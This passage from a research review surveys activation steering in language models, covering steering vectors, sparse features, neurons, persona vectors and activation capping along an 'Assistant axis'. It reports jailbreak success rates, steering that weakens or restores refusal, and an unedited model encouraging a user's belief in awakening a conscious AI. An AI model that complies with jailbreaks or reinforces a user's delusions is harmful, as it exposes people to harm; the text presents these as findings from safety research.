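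The average direction for politeness is at 15 degrees, within 15 degrees of all four vectors. The average direction for fairness is at 40 degrees, and two of the vectors are 40 degrees away from it. For those two, each unit of push along the vector comes with 0.84 units of push perpendicular to it (the tangent of 40°), compared with at most 0.27 for politeness.

Real concepts rotate less than this. Across the three models, granularity ranged from 0.73 to 1.30. Granularity can fall below 1 when the direction varies more across prompt pairs than across questions.

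Better prompts would remove only a small part of the disagreement. On average, the question accounted for 42 per cent of the variation in direction and the prompt pair for 16 per cent. The remaining 42 per cent depended on the particular combination of the two. When Robertson and colleagues gave less weight to inconsistent prompt pairs, steering scores improved by only 0.1 points out of 100.

### What granularity predicts

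A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 100 on how strongly it expressed the concept and on how coherent it was. The steering score is the average of the two ratings, so a perfectly coherent answer that doesn't express the concept at all scores 50.

Concepts with higher granularity tended to have lower best scores. Across 60 cases (20 concepts in each of three models), the correlation was −0.46, so granularity accounts for about a fifth of the variation in best scores. Part of this correlation comes from differences between models, since Gemma 3 27B had both the lowest average granularity and the highest average score. Based on the published values for each concept, the correlation is about −0.52 in Gemma 2 2B, −0.46 in Llama 3.3 70B and only −0.17 in Gemma 3 27B. Removing the differences between the models' averages reduces the pooled correlation to about −0.37.

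Predictions for single concepts are therefore unreliable. In Gemma 3 27B, apathy had a low granularity of 0.82 but the worst steering score, 74, while a habit of bringing up charts and graphs had a granularity of 1.11 and scored 91. The scoring method may penalise apathy itself, since prompting did even worse on it, averaging 64 with a coherence of 46. The steering score also doesn't measure changes in unrelated behaviour, so these correlations are not evidence that an edit with low granularity has few side effects.

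Granularity is only loosely related to how narrow a concept is. Robertson and colleagues observe that specific concepts roughly tend to have high granularity and abstract ones low. But a habit of mentioning encryption, which is quite specific, had the second-lowest granularity in Gemma 3 27B, and "evil", which is very general, was above 1 in all three models. A broad value that takes different forms in different situations could easily rotate more than a narrow one.

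### Poor search or a missing direction

When steering fails, the model may have no single direction for the concept, or the editor may have applied a good direction at the wrong layer or strength. Robertson and colleagues think the second explanation is often right. Many studies steer every concept at one fixed layer, but the best layer varies widely. In Llama 3.3 70B, steering worked best at layer 5 with a strength of 1 for a professional tone, and at layer 44 with a strength of 2.5 for hedging. If an experiment used only one of these layers, the concept best steered at the other could look hard to steer.

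Llama has about 80 layers, which with nine strengths gives more than 700 combinations to search. Testing each one takes several minutes because the model must answer 100 questions and a judge must score the answers. Robertson and colleagues used an optimiser that chooses each new combination based on earlier results, and allowed it 50 trials. It took 13.7 trials on average to reach 95 per cent of the best score in its run. Concepts with higher granularity tended to need more trials (r = 0.44).

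The difference vectors also help locate good layers before any steering. When Robertson and colleagues limited the search to the 15 layers where these vectors agreed most, the average number of trials fell to 8.2 and the best score hardly changed. This restriction noticeably reduced the best score in eight of the 60 cases. For the Golden Gate Bridge in Gemma 2 2B, the best layers were outside the 15, and the restricted search lost about 9 points.

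The results in Gemma 3 27B support the view that good settings often exist. The best vector scored higher than the average prompt for ten of the 20 concepts and was never more than 6 points behind. This comparison favours steering, because the search chose its settings using the same questions that produced the final scores. The results in the other models support the view less. Even after the search, the best score for "evil" was 60 in Llama and 55 in Gemma 2 2B, barely above the 50 that a coherent answer gets without the concept. Safety training may make "evil" unusually difficult to steer towards, but searching more layers and strengths seems unlikely to raise these scores much.

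SteerEval's results fit only part of the account. Xu and colleagues searched over strengths but used one layer per model, layer 20 in Gemma, so they may have underestimated difference of means. But the trained vector produced many of the required terms at that same layer, so a usable direction existed there that difference of means did not find. An editor may need to search over ways of computing the direction as well as over layers and strengths.

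### Abstract and specific behaviours

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared a wider range of targets. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours in five categories, which they ordered from least abstract to most complex: formatting habits, stock characters such as pirates and vegans, personality traits, misaligned behaviour such as deception, and imitations of public figures. They used difference-of-means vectors at layer 15, and GPT-4.1 scored how well each answer displayed the behaviour, from 0 to 100. The table compares steering with prompting the same model.

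| Category | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Stock characters | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Formatting gave mixed results. Steering produced double spacing reliably but often did worse than prompting on capital letters.

Robertson and colleagues cite this study as a sign that abstract concepts are often easier to steer than very specific ones. But the scores don't follow Bas and Novak's own ordering, since steering worked best in the middle of the range and worst at the most complex end. Bas and Novak instead distinguish dispositions from knowledge. A vector can make a model more neurotic or more flattering because these traits affect how it says almost anything. Imitating Marie Curie also requires facts about her life and work, which one added vector doesn't seem to retrieve. If this is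 right, a narrow value edit should be feasible when it changes an attitude the model can already express, and harder when the model has to recall detailed facts to act on it.

The evidence for this distinction is limited because Bas and Novak steered every behaviour at the same layer, and they acknowledge that other layers might work better for the categories that did badly. Steering also damaged the responses heavily, with relevance to the question averaging 44, compared with about 80 under prompting, and coherence falling from about 88 to 49. These averages cover all trials, apparently including steering strengths well beyond the point where the behaviour was most visible, so a well-chosen strength would probably do less harm.

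Bas and Novak also tested whether a vector's success could be predicted from how far apart its positive and negative examples were. Across the 50 behaviours, they found almost no correlation (r = −0.045). Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found a strong one, of 0.76, across six models and 38 datasets. They divided the squared distance between the two averages by the spread within each group:

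separation = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖² ÷ (variance of positive activations + variance of negative activations)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations for the positive and negative examples, and each variance is summed over all coordinates. Two averages 10 units apart are well separated if the examples in each group lie within 2 units of their average, but not if the examples are scattered over 50 units. Dividing by the spread may therefore explain part of the disagreement.

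The two studies also measured success differently. Bhattarai and Alhanai used multiple-choice questions and measured how quickly the log-odds of the wanted answer rose with steering strength. Bas and Novak scored free text, and a vector can change the log-odds of a fixed answer efficiently but still produce rambling prose. Bas and Novak's separation measure is also unclear, because they describe it once as a difference in activations and elsewhere as a difference in how strongly the examples express the trait. Their null result is therefore weak evidence against using activations to predict which edits will work, but the correlation of 0.76 has not yet been shown for free text.

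## Sparse features compared with dense directions

Bas and Novak, SteerEval, and Robertson and colleagues mostly steered with dense vectors computed from example texts. A sparse autoencoder divides the activation into much smaller units, but the evidence so far mostly suggests that this does not give finer control. Sparse features have steered less well than plain instructions and have shown no general advantage over dense directions. Forecasts of which features will have side effects are only moderately accurate. The advantage of sparse features is in finding targets for which nobody has written examples.

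### AxBench and the problem of choosing a feature

AxBench, a benchmark released in January 2025, made the first large comparison. It took its concepts from the automatically written labels of features in public autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each concept, it compared the labelled feature with prompting, fine-tuning and several dense directions. A judge model rated each output from 0 to 2 for the concept, the instruction and fluency. As in SteerEval, the overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

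Sparse features averaged about 0.2 and prompting about 0.9. Difference of means scored somewhat higher than the features but still far below prompting. Because a single zero makes the harmonic mean zero, an average of 0.2 could come from one answer in ten getting full marks and the other nine scoring zero. The average therefore doesn't show whether the features steered every answer weakly or a few answers well.

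Defenders of sparse features replied that AxBench had often steered with the wrong feature. It chose each feature by its label, which describes the texts that activate the feature, not its effect on the output. Later in 2025, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued that features steer well if the editor selects the right ones. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) report in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that Arad and colleagues found that a feature seldom scores highly both for responding to a concept and for producing it.

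Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, picked 300 features in Gemma 2 9B that were more active on harmful prompts than on neutral text, then kept only the 75 that measurably shifted the model's output. In Llama 3.1 8B all 300 passed this test, so the share of features that fail it varies between dictionaries.

Even careful reading of labels may not show which feature will steer a model. In a test reported in its Transformer Circuits Thread in May 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team collected ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions. In each group, only one feature had a steering effect on a given prompt when the team multiplied its activity by a negative number. For the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", three candidates looked related to blue. The later features that each candidate feeds into were a better guide than the descriptions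 to which one would work.

The other reply concerned steering strength. An attempt to make Llama 3.1 8B obsessed with the Eiffel Tower found that steering one feature worked only in a narrow range of strengths, around half the length of a typical activation. After a search over strengths, the combined score reached about 0.45, still below the score from a direct instruction. The model and concept differed from AxBench's, so the rise from 0.2 is only a rough indication of how much tuning can help. Steering several Eiffel Tower features together added little, which suggests that when a concept is split across features, steering all of them may not solve the problem.

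### The cost in accuracy and coherence

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that automates the choice of features and their values. It takes a description such as "be funny", generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds features that distinguish them, and sets a value for each, so it edits several features at once.

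In February 2026, Sprejer and colleagues reported results for 14 behaviours, including humour, empathy, a diplomatic tone and misleading answers. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B answered 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject, and had to reason in writing before choosing an option. GPT-4o mini scored the reasoning for coherence and for the requested behaviour, each out of 5. The table averages the results over all 14 behaviours.

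| Model and measure | No request | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| Llama 8B, coherence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Llama 8B, accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B, behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| Llama 70B, coherence | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Llama 70B, accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

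Compared with prompting, Auto Steer produced more of the requested behaviour but reduced accuracy by 20 points in the smaller model and 13.5 in the larger one. The losses were worst for behaviours that the models don't normally show in an exam. Steering the 8B model towards humour reduced its accuracy to 32 per cent, and steering it towards an educational, accessible style reduced it to 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing. Some of this loss may come from missing answer markers, because Sprejer and colleagues counted any response without the required marker as wrong. For conciseness and diplomacy, accuracy stayed at about 61 per cent.

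Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting offers the best balance, but their prompts barely changed the behaviour. In the 70B model, the average behaviour score rose by 0.02 points with a prompt and by 0.48 with Auto Steer. An intervention this weak will also do almost no damage, so it would be fairer to lower the steering strength until both methods had the same effect on behaviour, and then compare accuracy.

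The last column gives better evidence that the damage is avoidable. In the 8B model, prompting and steering together produced more of the behaviour and higher accuracy than steering alone. Some of the lost accuracy must therefore come from how Auto Steer edits the activations rather than from the difficulty of being funny or emotional while answering exam questions.

The study includes no dense directions, so it can't show that sparse features are the cause of this weakness, which dense vectors share. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* reported in 2024 that dense vectors consistently degraded performance, often severely, and that many studies measured this poorly or not at all. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that they also fail when a behaviour has no coherent direction.

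### Steering with individual neurons

If small units were enough for fine control, an editor might not need an autoencoder, because the model already contains small units of its own. Each layer has a part called the multilayer perceptron (MLP), made up of thousands of neurons. When a neuron is active, it adds a fixed vector w to the residual stream in proportion to its activity a:

contribution of one neuron = a w

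Researchers can steer with w just as they steer with a feature's decoder direction.

Interpretability researchers turned away from neurons because many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of text, but several groups reconsidered in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons were as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. In November, Goodfire's *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) similarly described neurons as sparse units that allow concise descriptions and predictable behaviour.

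In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, steered open-weight models with neurons chosen without any labelled examples. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions, and a readout of what each neuron contributes to the output. These neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods.

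Reading a neuron's output matters for the same reason as reading a feature's. The companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" when a prompt concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper or who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automatically written label for the neuron's inputs leaves out the name. Judged by its inputs, the neuron seems to mix hacking with scripture, but it adds only a single name to the output. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

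Editing a neuron with a tidy output can still have broad effects. Suppressing the "John" neuron to hinder answers to questions about password cracking would also affect answers to questions about the Bible. Pushing one neuron hard can even change how the model describes itself. The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B up and down, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?". In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4 per cent, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. With one neuron pushed up, it said it was a smallpox virus. The pushes were large, between 0.5 and 1.25 times the length of a typical activation, so the results are better evidence of what large pushes do than of what the neurons normally do.

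If neurons chosen with attention to their output steer about as well as trained vectors, then small units can steer well, and the poor results of sparse features can't be blamed on their size. The main difficulty is choosing the right units. Neuron steering also weakens the case for autoencoders, because it requires no extra training and avoids an autoencoder's reconstruction error.

### Whether a label names a cause

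Editors usually check a feature's label by steering with the feature once, at a typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argued in May 2026 that one such test can confirm a wrong or incomplete label. They proposed a steering grid. Its columns are strengths, from strongly negative to strongly positive, and its rows are three kinds of edit: the feature alone, several features together, and random directions that disturb the activation by the same amount.

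In Qwen3-1.7B, a feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer" was most active on sentences such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". If the feature caused disclaimers, raising it should produce at least as many disclaimers as before. The table shows the results on eight questions about the model's identity, along with results for a second feature, labelled "humans creating art", which behaved more simply. For the second feature, the table shows how often answers used philosophical vocabulary.

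| Feature and measure | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-disclaimer: disclaimers | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Humans creating art: philosophical vocabulary | 0% | 9.7% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 91.7% |

At a strength of 500, the model often dropped its disclaimer and adopted a contemplative voice, saying it was "deep in contemplation and introspection". The feature's label described the kind of text in which it is normally active, but not all the effects the direction can have.

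Heavy repetition complicates the Qwen result. At a steering strength of 500, only 12 of 96 answers were free of it, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Standard checks for broken text found no problem because they test for repeated words and very short answers, not repeated phrases. An editor who relies on these checks could overestimate the range of safe strengths.

In a clearer example from Gemma 2 2B, lowering a similar disclaimer feature by 200 reduced disclaimers from 97.2 to 61.1 per cent and raised the share of answers written in a collective "we" voice from 5.6 to 100 per cent. About 89 per cent of these answers were free of heavy repetition. The fall in disclaimers was expected from the feature's label, but the "we" voice was not. It appeared even in answers that kept a disclaimer, so it was more an addition than a replacement. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also screened the 50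 highest-ranked features in Qwen and found no other coherent switch. They caution that the screen could easily have missed some, because most of Qwen's text had already broken down at the strengths where its style changed.

The second row of the grid shows a risk of using several narrow features to cover a broad target. In Qwen, suppressing any one of three features related to philosophy and self-description at a strength of −500 left recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact. Suppressing all three together produced recipes with a normal layout but meaningless codes in place of some ingredients.

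Some of this difference comes from size. If an editor adds three vectors of length one, the squared length of their sum is

3 + 2 × (sum of the three pairwise cosine similarities)

For these features the similarities were −0.018, 0.236 and 0.110, which gives a length of 1.91. The joint edit at −500 was therefore almost as large as a single edit at −1,000. To separate the effect of an edit's size from that of its direction, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also steered with 50 random directions that changed the activation's length and angle by about the same amount. Strings of meaningless codes appeared in 6 of 2,400 answers with random directions, 1 of 90 with a single feature at −1,000, and 7 of 72 with the three features together.

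Random directions also reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by a third, as much as the single feature did. Five other sets of three features, matched for size, never produced the codes but caused more ordinary repetition than the original set. The direction of an edit therefore affected both the kind and the amount of damage. Three features that each pass a test of specificity still need to be tested as a group.

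### Forecasting side effects from geometry

Testing every candidate at many strengths is slow. Two studies examined whether an editor could rank features in advance from properties of the autoencoder, such as how close a feature's decoder direction is to those of other features. A feature is called crowded if it has many close neighbours. If two directions of length one have a cosine similarity of c, adding α times the first also adds αc along the second, so crowding could plausibly affect both how well a feature steers and what else it disturbs.

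Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered 300 features in each of four models and measured two things. Stability is how consistently the feature changes the model's next-token scores across different texts. If Δᵢ is the change in those scores on text i, then

stability = mean cosine similarity between Δᵢ and the average Δ

Spread is the number of features at a later layer that move by more than a small threshold. Duan fitted a simple regression to predict both measures from statistics available before steering, such as crowding, how often features are active together, and how strongly each direction directly affects the output. Duan then used the regression to rank features outside the fitting data, and compared those predicted to be clean with those predicted to be messy on new texts, with 25 to 32 features in each group.

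The first two columns of results give the rank correlation between predicted and measured values for held-out features. The last two give spread divided by the overall size of the change in the model's output. An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

| Model | Forecast of stability | Forecast of spread | Stability, clean and messy | Spread per effect, clean and messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
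| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.61, 0.54 | 3.49, 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.88, 0.80 | 0.68, 0.71* |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.17, 0.21* | 0.43, 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.22, 0.21* | 0.21, 0.28 |

The forecasts are well above chance, but the practical gains are uneven. Choosing features predicted to be clean reduced spread by about a quarter in Llama, 13 per cent in GPT-2 and only 4 per cent in Gemma. It improved stability only in the two smallest models. In Gemma and Llama, even the features predicted to be clean had a stability of around 0.2, so their effects still varied greatly from one text to another.

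The best single predictor also differed between models. In GPT-2 it was how crowded a feature was, with more crowded features disturbing more of the later features (a correlation of 0.47). In Llama it was the strength of a feature's direct effect on the output (0.46). An editor would therefore have to refit the forecast for each model, which requires steering a few hundred features first.

Duan's measure of spread also captures the side effects that matter to users only indirectly. It counts changes to features inside the model, which may or may not change its answers about age or immigration. The measure then divides by the total change in output, which treats all of that change as desired, so a feature that disturbs many unrelated words can look more targeted than it is.

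In September 2026, Khan and colleagues tried to predict a different quantity, the steering strength a feature needs. For each feature, they recorded the lowest strength that raised refusal by ten percentage points on 100 prompts from a safety benchmark. Crowded features tended to need less strength. The rank correlation between crowding and required strength was −0.55 at the best layer of Gemma 2 9B and between −0.29 and −0.51 at two layers of Gemma 2 2B, but it disappeared at a deeper layer of that model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest correlation was −0.27.

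They also tested whether geometry could separate easy features, which needed a strength of at most 3, from the rest. The area under the ROC curve, the probability that the forecast ranks a random easy feature above a random hard one, ranged from 0.61 to 0.82 across settings (random guessing gives 0.5). But in cross-validation, their regression explained almost none of the variation in the required strength. The forecast can suggest which features to try first, but the editor still has to search for the right strength.

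The measurements were rough. The keyword test caught only 57.5 per cent of refusals. At one layer, Khan and colleagues excluded about 24 per cent of the completions because they were too broken, so some of the recorded strengths were high enough to damage the model's text.

The two studies together suggest a conflict between steering a feature easily and keeping the effect narrow. Crowding made features easier to steer in several models but, at least in GPT-2, also made them disturb more of their surroundings. Both results would follow if pushing one feature also moves its neighbours and some of those neighbours help produce the behaviour. The edit would then have a broader effect than the feature's label suggests.

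The better choice is not obvious, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a crowded feature reaches the target at a strength of 2 and has neighbours with a similarity of 0.5, while an isolated one needs a strength of 5 and has neighbours with a similarity of 0.1. The crowded feature moves each neighbour by 1, and the isolated one moves each by only 0.5. But by the rule that general damage grows with the square of the strength, the isolated feature does about six times as much harm to the model's predictions. Duan steered every feature at the same strength, and Khan and colleagues left side effects for later work. So neither study measured side effects at the strength each feature needs, which an editor would use to choose between them.

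### One vector with four behaviours

All these forecasts assume that an edit's strength changes the size of its effects but not their kind. The illustration in the first section assumed this too, since α multiplied every effect equally and so kept the ratio of wanted to unwanted effects fixed. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, showed in November that this assumption can fail completely. Hewitt trained a single vector that, when added at four different strengths, steered a model towards four different tasks, one of them writing with negative sentiment. At each strength, the model performed only the task assigned to that strength.

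In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors, each of which steered well for its own task. Their sum steered for a third, unrelated task. Both results contradict the usual form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which a longer vector means more of the same concept and adding two vectors combines their concepts.

Later layers can behave this way because they contain units that switch on only above a threshold. As an invented example, suppose that strengthening v by α affects two behaviours as follows:

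negative tone = ReLU(α − 2) − 2 ReLU(α − 4)

refusal = ReLU(α − 5)

At a strength of 1, nothing happens. At 4, negative tone is 2 and refusal is 0. At 6, the second unit cancels the first, so negative tone returns to 0 and refusal is 1. An editor who tested this vector only at 4 would call it a narrow edit to tone, while testing only at 6 would suggest a refusal edit. Adding vectors can cause a similar problem. If a unit switches on only when the combined push exceeds 5, two vectors at a strength of 4 each leave it off when used alone but switch it on together.

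The same direction may produce a narrow edit at one strength, α, and a broad edit at another. An edit's breadth is the set of behaviours it noticeably changes. Each behaviour responds to α in its own way, so increasing α can add behaviours to this set or remove them.

Steering strength also affects both the activation's angle to the concept and its length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* (2026) separates these two changes and finds that steering methods differ mainly in how they couple them. If v is perpendicular to the activation, a push of half the activation's length turns it by 27 degrees and lengthens it by 12 per cent. A push equal to its length turns it by 45 degrees and lengthens it by 41 per cent. Doubling the push in this case less than doubles the turn but more than triples the lengthening, so later layers receive a different mixture of the two.

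Hewitt used training to search for vectors with these properties, which shows that they exist but not how often ordinary edits behave the same way. A critic could object that features and differences of means are more natural and would not behave this way. Hewitt replies that nobody has given a good reason to call them more natural and that trained vectors steer better, but accepts that some directions may be truly linear. Xu and colleagues measured nearly straight lines at small strengths, which supports a limited form of linearity. However, an ordinary autoencoder feature produced the "we" voice in Gemma, which suggests that vectors can cause qualitative changes without being trained to do so.

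The safest approach for an editor is to measure coverage and specificity at the exact strength the edit will use, and to repeat the tests whenever that strength changes. Some methods, such as clamping and AlphaSteer, vary the strength from input to input, so an editor using them should test the whole range of strengths that real inputs produce.

### Where sparse features have an advantage

To find a dense direction, an editor must know the target in advance and write or generate examples of it. An autoencoder learns its features without being told what to look for, so it can reveal distinctions the editor had not considered. O'Brien and colleagues found candidate refusal features from one prompt, and one of them preserved the difference between harmful and harmless requests better than the feature they chose. A single dense direction would have given them no alternatives to compare.

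This advantage is largest for unfamiliar targets, because a language model can quickly write hundreds of contrasting examples for a familiar one, such as politeness or refusal. Features save work only in the search, because the editor still needs test prompts to choose a strength and check what the feature does.

Features are also easier to inspect than dense vectors, which combine several components. Each feature comes with a list of texts on which it was active, and an editor can trace its effects on later features, as in the sapphire example. The list is incomplete evidence of what the feature does, as the steering grids show, but it gives the editor a specific claim to test. The editor can also use the same feature dictionary to check which other features an edit changes, even if the edit uses a dense direction.

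After its study of social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic suggested that larger dictionaries might provide cleaner features, but the evidence is thin so far. When Khan and colleagues moved from about 16,000 features to 65,000 at the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, the average strength needed stayed at 3.39, and nearly the same number of features failed to reach the threshold. Duan compared dictionaries of 32,000 and 128,000 features in Llama and found that the forecasts remained useful in the larger one, but choosing features by them no longer reliably reduced spread. Neither comparison measured off-target changes in behaviour, which finer features would have to reduce to be useful.

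## Editing a model's whole character

The targets an editor can choose range in size from single features and neurons to traits such as sycophancy or evil, and the whole character of the helpful assistant. Editing a trait can change refusal more than it changes the trait. A more cautious edit, which acts mostly when the model drifts out of character, has cut harmful answers with no measured loss of ability. Training also changes character, but it is hard to predict how far the change will spread. Training on one narrow kind of bad answer can make a model behave worse in general, while training on good behaviour often affects only situations like the training examples.

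### From a description to a persona vector

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions for character traits. The editor writes only a short description of the trait. A language model turns this into instructions to display the trait, instructions to avoid it, and questions that should bring out the difference. The target model answers the questions under both sets of instructions, and the persona vector is the difference of means between the two sets of answers. The vector's breadth therefore depends on how general the description is.

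Adding a vector for evil to a model can change the whole character of the text it writes. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives an example in which the model continued a neutral sentence about someone who discovers a flaw in a system. With the vector added, the person longed to use the flaw to wreak havoc on the world. A judge model scored the text 90 out of 100 for evil and 88 for coherence, though other steered texts were less coherent.

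Developers usually want to reduce a bad trait, so they subtract its vector. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, did this for sycophancy and hallucination in three chat models. The models' trait scores started between 4 and 34 per cent, and subtraction brought them all below 6 per cent. Coherence stayed above 89 per cent except when they subtracted the hallucination vector from Llama 3.1 8B at the highest strength, which lowered it to 40 per cent.

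Reducing a trait may not require a vector made for that trait. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) used vectors for critical roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, to reduce sycophancy. The best of these had 68 per cent of the effect of a purpose-made vector in a Gemma model and 98 per cent in a Qwen model. The sceptic and judge vectors introduced no errors on a test of 16 factual questions, which is too small to rule out a loss of general ability. A role's name only partly indicated how well its vector worked.

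### Steering during training and afterwards

When fine-tuning data might teach a model a bad trait, developers can also use preventative steering, in which they add the persona vector for that trait during training and remove it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training changes the weights less to produce it.

Suppose fitting the data requires a sycophancy of 10 and the model starts at 2. Without steering, training must add 8 through the weights. If a steering vector adds 6 during training, training needs to add only 2 through the weights, and sycophancy is 4 once the developer removes the vector. Chen and Arditi recommended this method in September 2025 because it preserved accuracy on MMLU.

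Tang and colleagues checked whether preventative steering also preserved refusal. They fine-tuned each model on data that displayed one of the traits, which raised its trait score to between 89 and 100 per cent. They then repeated the training with the vector added at various strengths. The table compares training without the vector to training with it at the highest strength, 3. "Attacks" is the share of harmful requests from the HarmBench test that the model fulfilled.

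| Model | Trait in the data | Trait score at strength 3 | Attacks, no steering | Attacks, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

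The hallucination vector changed refusal far more than it changed hallucination. MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points as the vector's strength increased. Attacks succeeded far more often after training on the hallucination data than after training on the sycophancy data, which suggests that the hallucination data weakened refusal. Much of the vector's effect on refusal probably came from preventing this weakening during training.

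Tang and colleagues infer that the vector acts more strongly on refusal than on hallucination, but their trait score may exaggerate the difference. Most of the fall in attacks came at vector strengths up to 1.25, where the models still scored above 96 per cent for hallucination. A score so close to its maximum can't show much change, even if the tendency to hallucinate has weakened.

The safety tests also gave different results. In Qwen 2.5 14B, preventative steering against sycophancy left the HarmBench result unchanged but raised compliance with XSTest's unsafe prompts from 42 to 59 per cent. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

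These experiments can't show whether steering works better during training or afterwards. Tang and colleagues subtracted the vectors from the original chat models, which had never been trained to display the traits, so low trait scores were much easier to reach. A fair comparison would subtract the vector from the fine-tuned model and measure refusal and MMLU accuracy under both methods.

### A direction for the assistant's character

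In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that represents the assistant's whole character. They had three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, including consultants, jesters and ghosts. In each role, each model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts. A judge model removed the answers that didn't express the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest.

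The main way in which the roles differed was how much they resembled an assistant. Evaluators and consultants were at one end of the first principal component, and bards and ghosts were at the other. The models agreed closely on this ordering, with correlations above 0.92. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant axis as another difference of means:

v = mean of h as the default assistant − mean of h over the role-played characters

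Steering away from the assistant's end made the models more likely to claim a human life story or an invented name, and strong steering in that direction often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the assistant's end made the models more resistant to jailbreaks that ask them to play a harmful character.

Models also drift along the axis without any steering. In simulated conversations, they stayed near the assistant's end when the subject was coding or writing, but moved away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The further a model was from the assistant's end after one turn, the more often it answered a harmful question in the next (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). However, the roles of angel and demon were about equally far from the assistant's end, even though the demon gave more harmful answers. An edit along this axis will therefore pull the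 model back from harmless characters as well as harmful ones.

### How activation capping works

Activation capping sets a minimum, τ, for the activation's component along the axis. If v has length one, the formula that Lu and colleagues use is equivalent to

h′ = h + max(τ − v · h, 0) v

The edit adds nothing when v · h is at or above τ, and otherwise adds just enough to reach τ. For example, if τ is 10, activations with components of 12, 9 and 2 receive additions of 0, 1 and 8. Ordinary steering at a strength of 8 would move all three by 8, as would conditional steering once switched on.

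Lu and colleagues capped eight layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 in Llama 3.3 70B, because capping a single layer had little useful effect. They set the threshold τ at the 25th percentile of the values in a large sample of default and role-played answers. This was also close to the assistant's average, so the cap may act more often than readers would expect from the phrase "outside the normal range". If ordinary answers are spread evenly around that average, about half fall below it, though most would need only a small correction.

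With the best settings, capping reduced harmful answers to 1,100 jailbreak prompts by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. These are strong results for such a broad edit, but jailbreaks had succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time in the unedited models, so at least a quarter still worked after capping. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold using these same tests, so results may be somewhat worse on new prompts.

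They then replayed several long conversations with the cap applied. In one, the unedited Qwen had encouraged a user's belief that they were awakening a conscious AI, even after the user mentioned their family was worried. The capped model gave more measured answers. In another conversation, the capped Llama recognised signs of serious distress that the unedited model had missed.

The ability tests leave out the legitimate requests that a cap is most likely to affect. Lu and colleagues found that requests for a particular authorial voice also moved the models away from the assistant persona, so the cap would act when a novelist asks for a bitter narrator. Over-refusal and creative writing quality need separate tests.

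A cap set in English would also cause problems in other languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the axis separately in 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. The cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, compared with 0.97 between two separate English runs. They found that the default assistant was above the English threshold only in English. In the other 30 languages, an English cap would change the model's ordinary state, with the largest changes in languages that have little text on the web.

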